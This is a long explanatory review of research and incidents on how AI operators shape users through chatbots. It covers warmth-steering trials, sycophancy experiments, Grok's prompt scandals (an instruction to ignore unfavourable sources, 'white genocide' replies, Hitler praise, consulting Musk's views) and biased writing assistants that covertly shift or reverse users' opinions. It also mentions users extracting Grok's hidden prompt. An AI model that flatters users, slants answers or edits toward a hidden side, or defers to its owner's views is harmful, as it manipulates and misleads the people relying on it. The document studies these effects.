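For the same amount of daily use, people given the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, and slightly lower on loneliness. But they also used the chatbot for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and a comparison at equal use leaves out any effect of that extra time. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot, in whatever form, ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. They chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as heavy use to loneliness. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly overall, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain these changes.

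Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the model's manner much more precisely. As a language model writes, it represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers, called a steering vector, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user through humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest. They then added a multiple of it to the model's internal state:

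*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the original state, *v* the steering vector and *λ* the dose. The model behaves as usual at *λ* = 0, is warmest at +1, and is cold and formal at −1. The team made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, and first checked with 297 people that higher doses came across as more relationship-seeking.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The table compares main-trial participants who had a relationship-seeking version (*λ* above 0) with those who had a relationship-avoiding one (*λ* below 0).

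| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |

On a scale from 0 to 100, the warmer versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Attachment grew over the month, as people became sadder at the thought of parting, and this sadness increased faster among those with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. They calculate that one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking rather than a relationship-avoiding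 model, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When they compared people who had a relationship-seeking model and discussed emotional topics with people who had neither, it was one additional person for every 11. These are trends in questionnaire answers over a month, not a diagnosis of addiction.

Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, around *λ* = 0.5, and fell at the highest dose. The lack of any effect on emotional health is evidence against both the worst fears about companion chatbots and their makers' claims, at least for ordinary adults over one month. Longer use may have different effects. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), users of the companion app Character.AI who kept up their companionship reported lower well-being about a year later, partly because they had less contact with people. But this survey did not randomly assign participants, and only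 439 of the 1,182 answered the second round.

Sycophancy can also change how people judge their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all, one of which the 2025 preprint describes in detail. In that experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who had the sycophantic one were a point more convinced they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured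 people's intentions and did not check whether they later apologised.

The effects may accumulate. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes five experiments, including one that followed people over time. That experiment assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, so it had the comparison group that Fang's trial lacked.

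### Affecting, predicting and aiming emotions

The claim that operators' updates affect users' emotions is easily confused with two others, that operators can predict the effect and that they can choose it.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. Replika's users blamed their sadness on a change made on a known date, and Kirk's randomized trial showed that a model's manner affects users' mood and attachment. The average effects are modest, a few points out of 100, but some individuals suffered much more.

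How well an operator can predict users' reactions to an update depends on what it has measured. Luka had a clear precedent in an earlier Replika update, which wiped companions' shared history with their users in December 2020. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) reports that the community grieved the loss rather than treating it as a mere inconvenience. Do and colleagues deliberately built their framework on risk factors that a company can assess before it makes a change, such as whether the change breaks up a relationship and whether users get help with the transition. They also cite an experiment in which warning people beforehand reduced their sense of loss.

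OpenAI, by contrast, failed to predict the effect of its own update in April 2025, and in August it removed a model that it soon had to bring back. In Fang's study, a designer who expected the more expressive voice to foster dependence would also have been wrong, at least at equal levels of use. A company that runs month-long trials can probably predict the direction of the average effect when it changes a chatbot's warmth, but it will have much more trouble predicting which users will react badly.

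The third claim has the least support, because nobody in these studies picked an emotion and produced it in a chosen person. Luka was trying to satisfy a regulator and OpenAI was trying to make a better-liked product, and neither set out to make users sad or dependent. Kirk's team did choose a dose and raise attachment with it, so an operator with similar skills could presumably do the same to its users on average. There is less evidence that an operator could target particular people. Kirk's team also randomly assigned people to a model with or without access to their earlier chats, and that access mostly had no effect on attachment or liking. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that closeness to a chatbot depended more on continued use than on personalisation. It also reports that different ways of personalising changed how much people disclosed and how open they were to advice, so some targeting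 may be possible.

### Whether protest restrains the operator

Users won concessions in all three episodes. Luka brought back the old companions, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days and restored GPT-4o after the August protest. A sceptic can fairly conclude that operators can't shape their users' emotions however they like, because people notice a change, complain and threaten to leave.

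User protest is a real but limited check on operators. Replika's users waited seven weeks for the old version, and those who joined after January had no right to it. The August protest kept GPT-4o available to paying subscribers for six more months, after which OpenAI removed it anyway. In April OpenAI acted on its own monitoring as well as on users' feedback, so protest was not the only cause of that reversal. Users also defend what they are attached to, which may not be what is good for them. Luka made its change after a regulator raised concerns about children, and GPT-4o had a reputation for telling people what they wanted to hear, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) noted.

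A more serious weakness is that all these changes were sudden, and the two that caused the most grief took away something people loved. Users might not protest against a pleasant change. The users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic update, and Cheng's participants preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. OpenAI might well have kept the April version if it had been half as flattering.

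A slow change would be even harder to notice. Kirk and colleagues used another model to score 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model of 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.3 in their trial, not far below the level at which attachment peaked. The rise drew no protest comparable to #Keep4o. Because it happened across many companies, it doesn't show that any one of them planned it. The lack of protest doesn't prove that users were harmed, either. Many people may prefer a friendlier chatbot, and a month with one did no measurable damage to their emotional health.

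## Grok: political answers changed through written instructions

In 2025, edits to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed its political answers several times. Three of these changes became public scandals. A fourth instruction, in a feature that explains posts on X, drew no comparable protest, and researchers did not measure its effect until 2026.

Grok has its own app and also runs on X, which Musk controls. X users can tag it in a conversation, and it replies in public.

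### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". It soon embarrassed him. Users who asked about misinformation on X got answers naming Musk as the worst offender, and some who asked which Americans deserved the death penalty got Donald Trump's name first. xAI dealt with the death penalty answers by adding a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases.

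On 23 February users reported another new line in Grok's instructions: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line applied to web search, so it removed unfavourable evidence before the model wrote its answer.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and edited the prompt without asking anyone. He said that xAI reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point". He also argued that the episode showed the value of letting users see the prompt.

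xAI had no public archive of its prompts at the time, but users could get Grok to reveal its instructions, and Babuschkin's confirmation settles what the line said. The company's openness was less complete than he suggested. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the same prompt told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin's explanation was that this only kept the text from slipping into answers by accident.

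The only evidence about who ordered the change is xAI's own statement. The line protected Musk, who owns the company, so he may have ordered it, but an employee could easily have added it hoping to please him. Even by xAI's account, one person was able to change what Grok told everyone about two of the most powerful men in the United States.

The reversal may not have lasted. In April The Decoder asked Grok again who spread the most misinformation on X. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 answered that it was hard to say, even when the reporter rephrased the question. According to xAI the prompt had not changed, so the reporter suspected that the company had adjusted the model in some other way, such as further training. This was a small test by one journalist, and Grok's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be open about its other controls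 as well.

### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On 14 May Grok began telling X users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. It did so in reply to unrelated questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match, and how often the streaming service HBO had changed its name. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the pattern, and CNBC reproduced it. When some users told Grok that it was off topic, it apologised and then brought up South Africa again.

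xAI published its explanation on 16 May. Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the reply bot on X at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke the company's internal policies, and whoever made it had got around the existing review process. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that the fault lasted a few hours.

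xAI promised three reforms, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that no employee could change the prompt without a review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

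The published prompts do not establish what the May instruction said. heise online found that they contained mostly technical directions. The May version also told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, as Fortune (2025) later noted, so heise online went too far in saying it saw no sign of an attempt to influence content. But such a general direction can't explain why Grok answered a question about baseball by discussing South Africa.

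Grok's own statements aren't reliable evidence of its instructions either. Several of its replies said it had been instructed to treat "white genocide" as real, but when CNBC asked whether it had instructions to promote the idea, its reply said it did not. A text that circulated as the temporary prompt also came from Grok, and a language model can invent such a text as easily as repeat a real one.

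xAI's admission is more informative, because it rules out a random malfunction. Somebody wrote an instruction on a political subject and put it into use. Musk had repeatedly promoted the "white genocide" claim himself, so many people assumed that he was behind it. Neowin noted that xAI did not disclose who made the change, and the company did not say what happened to that person. It could have been Musk, an employee acting on his known opinions, or someone who wanted to embarrass him.

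Whoever wrote the instruction probably did not intend Grok to raise the subject in answers about baseball. If the instruction had worked as intended, it might have affected only answers about South Africa, and far fewer people would have noticed.

The next day, Grok attributed the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust to "mainstream" sources and cast doubt on it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that a broad instruction to distrust mainstream narratives might have affected Grok's answers on a topic the instruction never mentioned. xAI did not clarify whether the two events were connected, and by 21 May Grok was answering both questions from mainstream academic sources.

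### July: praise for Hitler

The July episode began with a public complaint by Musk. In June a user objected when Grok replied that right-wing violence in America tended to be more deadly, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Over the 4 July weekend xAI changed the published prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. xAI also added a line telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints taken from the media were biased.

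On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic comments on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. The company's explanation did not involve the weekend's changes.

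To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which means removing one piece of a system at a time to see what changes. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced the findings. The company blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. The first was that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok joined in when a thread already contained hate speech.

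Outsiders could not check this against the public record. xAI had promised less than two months earlier to publish Grok's prompts. But Willison found, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that the published history never included the line about offending people, which xAI held responsible for the failure. The company updated its GitHub archive by hand, and Willison recommended automating the process.

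xAI's explanation may be correct, since copying the tone of a hateful thread would produce roughly what people saw. It was also convenient, because it blamed leftover code rather than a change that Musk had asked for. The two sets of instructions pushed in a similar direction, and their effects may have combined.

The other May reforms did not prevent the failure either. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but by its own timings the bot kept running until about three in the afternoon. Requiring someone to review every new prompt may also do little to stop an update that restores an old one.

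The evidence about intention is better for July than for the earlier cases, because Musk said publicly that he wanted different answers and the prompt changed within weeks. New York Times reporters later measured the effect, in a test summarised by The Decoder. They gave Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, together with the prompts that xAI had used on different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the 16 May prompt, but blamed the left under the July prompt. This supports the view that xAI moved Grok's answers to the right on purpose, though nothing suggests that anyone there wanted it to praise Hitler.

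A few days later, users found that Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question. In one case, its visible reasoning included a search for his views on American immigration policy. It did not search for his opinion when asked for the best type of mango. Nobody appeared to have written this slant into its instructions. The Decoder reported that the official prompt did not tell Grok to consult Musk and instead asked for sources representing all sides.

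xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had built it, and so looked up what the company or Musk had said. On 15 July xAI added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". If the explanation is right, a model can come to favour its owner without any instruction to do so, and reading the prompt would not reveal it.

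### The audit of "Explain this post"

X has an "Explain this post" button that asks Grok for background on another user's post. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these explanations favour one side of the abortion debate.

The researchers took 78 posts from a research collection, 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life, each by a different author. xAI had published the feature's prompt, so they could insert each post's address into the same text that X used and send it to a Grok model through xAI's developer interface. Grok could search the web and X, as it can in the real feature. Each answer contained three one-sentence claims. The researchers ran the prompt five times for each post, which produced 1,170 claims, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

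When a post was pro-choice, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported it and 10 per cent opposed it. When a post was pro-life, a majority supported it and only 4 per cent opposed it. The researchers summarised the difference in two measures. The first, support bias, compares how often Grok backed each kind of post:

*β*_sup = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

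The second, opposition bias, compares how often Grok contradicted each kind:

*β*_opp = P(pro-life claim | pro-choice post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-life post)

The support bias and the opposition bias would both be zero if Grok treated the two sides alike. In a statistical model that allowed for repeated answers to the same post, the estimated support bias was 0.24 (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.38), meaning Grok backed pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones. The estimated opposition bias was 0.04 (interval 0.01 to 0.08).

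These figures alone do not show that the prompt was responsible. The pro-life posts might have contained more statements that were easy to find support for, or the model might have acquired a slant in training. To separate these explanations, the researchers used the same method as xAI's engineers in July. The prompt contained four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, and they ran the whole test again four times, leaving out a different guideline each time. The effect of guideline *k* is then the bias with all four guidelines minus the bias without that one:

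Δ(*k*) = *β* − *β*(without *k*)

The posts, the model and the judge stayed the same, so a consistent difference between runs should come from the missing guideline.

A guideline to give context that was relevant and surprising or informative made neutral claims more common. One to use scientific studies and data made neutral claims less common. The third guideline was to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang, popular on the right, for being unafraid to say unfashionable things.) Adding this line to the other three produced many more pro-life claims and fewer pro-choice and neutral ones. It accounted for 0.20 of the support bias, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.28, and for 0.05 of the opposition bias. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant.

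With only 78 posts, a non-significant result doesn't rule out a smaller bias from other causes. The researchers also removed the whole guideline at once, so they can't tell whether the word "based", the phrase "mainstream narratives" or the combination caused the effect.

The audit is narrower than its title suggests, covering a single topic and only posts from 2016. It tested a reconstruction of the feature built from public parts, and the model behind the button on X may not behave exactly the same way. The judge was an AI working from 15 labelled examples, one of which appears twice. A biased judge could distort the overall figure of 0.24, but bias is less likely to explain the 0.20, because the same judge scored every version of the prompt.

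The labels also show which side a claim helps, not whether it is true. One of the judge's examples of a claim in favour of abortion was a statistic comparing the risk of dying from an abortion with the risk in childbirth. Grok's pro-life claims may therefore have been accurate, and the slant may have come from which facts it chose. The audit did not test whether the explanations changed any reader's mind, though the same paper includes a mathematical model of how such slants could spread through a network.

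The result is good evidence that a prompt's wording can tilt answers on a subject it never mentions, but much weaker evidence about motive. Whoever wrote the guideline may have wanted to correct what they saw as a left-wing bias in the sources Grok uses, without thinking about abortion. The result also makes The Decoder's guess about the Holocaust reply more plausible, because that case also involved a general instruction to distrust the mainstream.

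### Why the scandals were easier to catch

Users noticed the May change on the day it happened, and the July update lasted 16 hours. In both cases the replies were public and plainly wrong to readers of any political view. When Grok answered a question about baseball by discussing South Africa, users could see the error without a controlled comparison.

Someone who clicks "Explain this post" sees three sentences about one post, and each may look reasonable. Suppose that 35 per cent of the claims in Grok's explanations support the post when it is pro-choice and 59 per cent do when it is pro-life, which matches the gap of 0.24. A reader would have to classify about 64 independent claims of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. Claims in the same answer tend to resemble each other, so the reader would actually need more. Few people would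 read enough explanations on one subject to do this, or keep a tally of the claims.

Researchers could have detected the slant without seeing the prompt, by clicking the button on enough posts. They could trace it to one guideline only because xAI had published the prompt, which let them remove a line and run the rest. The New York Times also depended on the archive to recreate Grok's earlier answers. Among the other large American AI companies, only Anthropic gave outsiders a similar opportunity in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found no openness about the system prompts of OpenAI's, Google's or Meta's leading models.

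The guideline was public, but nobody could have predicted from its wording alone how it would affect Grok's answers about abortion. In this case, publishing it helped only after somebody ran an experiment.

### What xAI has published since

xAI kept changing Grok's prompts after the scandals. Besides the line about independent analysis, its edits of 15 July 2025 told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 had searched the web, found jokes about the Hitler episode and answered "MechaHitler". The permission to be politically incorrect, which xAI had removed from Grok 3's prompt, was present in Grok 4's.

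The same month, Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version, reportedly refused to reveal its instructions. Willison first treated this as a retreat from openness, but then added that it might be a display fault.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that xAI was still regularly releasing the full text of prompts used across its Grok products. The archive was still public about a year after xAI created it, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, and it included the prompt for the explanation feature. Tsirtsis and colleagues copied that prompt from the archive, and their copy still contained the guideline on mainstream narratives. xAI has since released several newer models, including Grok 4.7 in September 2026, and the archive may not contain the prompts those models use.

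## Writing assistants that shift opinions, alone and across a network

While Grok's explanations affect what people read on X, writing assistants affect what people write, and so what others read. Some complete sentences while the user types, as in Gmail and Google Docs, and others rewrite finished drafts. In both cases, the operator's model supplies words that go out under the user's name, so a slant in the model could influence both the user and their readers.

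### Autocomplete with a built-in opinion

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues tested the effect on writers in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. They published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote a short essay on a debatable issue in a custom word processor. As some of them typed, a language model suggested continuations of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

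The researchers had instructed the model to favour one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant writing an essay on whether the death penalty should be illegal. After the participant typed "In my view", the model continued the sentence by saying the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

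In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools, and the suggestions favoured it. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two comparison groups. One wrote without any help. The other read a list of the model's arguments before writing but got no suggestions. Afterwards everyone rated their opinion of standardized testing from 1 to 5, along with their opinions on unrelated topics, which helped to hide the study's purpose.

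People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone. That is equivalent to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is close to the immediate effect Hackenburg and colleagues found when chatbots argued openly, although the two studies used different topics and scales.

The list of arguments moved people less than the suggestions did, so new information can't fully explain the suggestions' effect. The researchers concluded that part of the effect came from people working the model's views into their own writing. The comparison is imperfect because a person can skim a list once and forget it, whereas the suggestions kept appearing.

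In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the suggestions leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. The opinions of people who saw the suggestions moved towards the model's position, while the control group's did not move. Differences in the groups' starting views are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

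About three-quarters of the participants who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking. The influence was covert because, although they knew an AI was helping them, they didn't know its suggestions favored one side.

The result also agrees with earlier work by some of the same researchers. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

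Nobody knows how long the shift lasts, because the experiments measured only short-term effects. If it faded as fast as the effect of the openly persuasive chatbots, less than a tenth of a point on the five-point scale would remain after several months. But people who write with an assistant every day see its suggestions repeatedly, and the experiments did not test whether repetition adds to the effect or whether people learn to ignore them.

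The short follow-up also limits how far the findings apply to elections. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that changing 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip a result. That may be true of a close race, but the experiments measured people's opinions on policies just after they had written about them, not how they voted.

### Why warnings did not help

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others right after it. Neither approach reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

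The difference may be that misinformation contains false claims, which a warned reader can look for and reject. The suggestion about the Eighth Amendment is a standard argument, which may convince even someone who knows the assistant is biased. The assistant is biased because it never offers arguments for the other side.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to suggestions as they write. They asked 19 people to write about social media with a biased assistant, then immediately replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writer had worked out what to say next. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

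Participants mostly judged a suggestion by whether they agreed with it, or at least didn't disagree. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants felt in control because they could always delete or change the text. A few resisted. One noticed how positive the suggestions were and decided not to use them, and another tried to type fast enough to stop them from appearing.

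This may help explain an odd result in Williams-Ceci's first experiment. About 30 per cent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too. They may have picked up its ideas and put them in their own words. Bhat and colleagues found signs of this in 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. Part of this link may exist because writers influenced the suggestions, since the assistant continued whatever they had begun. The 30 per cent also chose not to accept anything, so they may differ from other participants in ways that affect the comparison.

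It is still unclear why writing something should change the writer's opinion. Williams-Ceci lists three possibilities:

- People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, because a mismatch feels uncomfortable.
- They may infer their opinion from their own essay, much as an outsider would.
- The assistant's arguments may simply be the ones that come to mind when the survey asks what they think.

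The experiments weren't designed to tell these apart. If the third is right, the effect might fade as other arguments come back to mind. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before asking an AI for help, but the experiments didn't test whether this works.

The researchers chose the slant in these studies, so the results show what an operator could do rather than what any operator has done. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Naaman called bias explicitly built into AI interactions "a very plausible scenario". Ordinary assistants that nobody has told to take a side also change what people appear to think.

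### What happens when an AI edits a draft

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without slanting them toward any view. Each of 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with three political propositions, and for each one listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model then wrote its own version from the rating, the list or the paragraph, and the participant could edit that version until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without being told who or what had written them.

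Readers thought people sounded more politically extreme when they used AI, by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident, by 7.8 points. They also sounded more optimistic and less angry. Across 20 such ratings, the average change was 10.5 points when the model was given only the person's level of agreement. It was still 6.0 points when the model was given the full paragraph and asked only to "improve" it.

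Participants could have corrected all this, but they edited the model's text only 23 per cent of the time. They preferred the model's text to their own paragraph in 63 per cent of cases, often because they felt it expressed their opinion better. Yet most disliked the idea of an AI making their politics seem more extreme. Warnings didn't help here either. In a follow-up with 669 writers, people who read that AI tends to exaggerate political opinions edited its text no more often than people who read no warning.

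Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration either. When the researchers had the model write several versions and used a second program to choose the one closest to the writer's position, the exaggeration fell by 55 per cent. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's text also fell, from 59 to 49 per cent, so the operator has a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

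The edits also affected readers' opinions. In a separate experiment with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further towards the writer's position than paragraphs people had written alone. The difference was 2.9 points for paragraphs where the AI had changed the impression of the writer most, and there was no significant difference for those where it had changed that impression least.

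Exaggeration alone does not favour either side. If supporters and opponents of a policy both sound more extreme, the average of what they post may stay the same. It moves only if the edits favour one side.

### Edits that lean in one direction

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who also audited Grok's "Explain this post" feature, tested nine models for this kind of lean. Eight are free to download, and the ninth was GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for ChatGPT's free users. In one task, they asked the models to improve old Twitter posts while keeping "the user's voice and meaning". LinkedIn offered a similar tool for more than two years before dropping it in 2026. In a second task, the models turned single-sentence arguments into posts. The two tasks covered 13 topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy.

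The researchers used software to score each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If *x* is the score of the original post and *y* the score of the edited one, the bias is

*β* = *y* − *x*

A positive average means the model pushes posts towards the "in favour" side. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, pushed the Twitter posts towards "in favour" on five of the six topics and towards "against" on the sixth, atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though the bias was not statistically significant for some combinations of model and topic.

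The five topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so political sympathy can't be the only cause. The models may just tend to use positive language, which would fit the optimism that Röttger and colleagues found. That tendency can still have political effects, because it helps whichever side is "for" something.

The main analysis left out posts that changed sides altogether, because users would probably not publish them. Such reversals were common with some models:

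| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

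Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, but on feminism, climate change and abortion its reversals went mostly the same way.

Some reversals look like misreadings. One post mocked alarm about ice cracking in summer and carried the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral 3 8B missed the sarcasm and produced an earnest warning tagged #ClimateAction. Other reversals are harder to explain that way, such as when Llama 3.1 8B took a post that called abortion murder and returned one tagged #ProChoice.

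The scoring software makes mistakes too. It agreed with human labels on about 87 per cent of the Twitter posts, but on only 82 per cent of those about feminism. Random errors would produce reversals in both directions, so they don't explain the gap between 60.8 and 0.4 per cent. But the software might score upbeat, polished wording as support, which would exaggerate the bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend repeating the test with human readers.

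Asking a model for its opinions may not reveal how it edits. The models' stated views and editing biases were only moderately correlated (0.41, where 1 is a perfect match). For example, the models spoke well of atheism when asked but tended to edit posts against it.

The researchers also showed that an operator could choose the direction of the bias. They added a sentence such as "You strongly support conservative views" to the system prompt of Gemma 3 12B. As the added sentence became more conservative, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

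### How a small bias could spread

One edited post changes little. To study what happens when many people read and respond to each other's edited posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a mathematical model of opinion that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), starting from an innate opinion that never changes. In every round, people update their opinion:

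new opinion = *λ* × innate opinion + (1 − *λ*) × average opinion in neighbours' posts

A person's neighbours are the people whose posts they read, and the average gives more weight to neighbours who influence that person more. The number *λ* measures stubbornness, from 0 for someone who adopts whatever their neighbours seem to think to 1 for someone who never changes their opinion.

The AI edits each post before the neighbours read it. In the simplest version, it turns an opinion *x* into

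*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*

Here *ν* is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. It pulls every other opinion towards *ν* with strength 1 − *m*. This is like giving everyone an extra neighbour who always holds the opinion *ν*.

If everyone posted their innate opinion once, the AI would change the average post by (1 − *m*) times the gap between *ν* and the average innate opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this the one-off bias. They proved that the average opinion eventually shifts by

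(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)) × one-off bias

The proof assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and that each person influences others as much in total as others influence them. A network with celebrities would break the second assumption.

Suppose people are mildly against a policy, with an average opinion of 0.40, while the AI's neutral point is 0.8 and *m* is 0.9. The AI raises the average post from 0.40 to 0.44, a one-off bias of 0.04.

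If *λ* is 0.3, people give 30 per cent of the weight to their innate opinion and 70 per cent to what they read. After one round, the average opinion is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.428. In the next round, people express this higher opinion in their posts, and the AI raises it again, to about 0.465. The average opinion then rises to 0.446, so it has moved by more than the one-off bias. The increases get smaller each round, and the average settles near 0.476, a total shift of 1.89 times the one-off bias.

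With more stubborn people, the network weakens the bias. If *λ* is 0.6, the factor is 0.625 and the average settles at 0.425. For an AI of this strength, the shift exceeds the one-off bias only if *λ* is below about 0.47. A factor below 1 can still matter, because the one-off bias changes the content of posts, while the final shift is in what people think.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on real networks, most often one from Twitter with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower connections. They replaced the simple formula for the AI with curves fitted to Gemma's edits. In the main set-up, 60 per cent of users had the AI edit all their posts, and average stubbornness was 0.3. The average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias on every topic, and further when the bias was stronger. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

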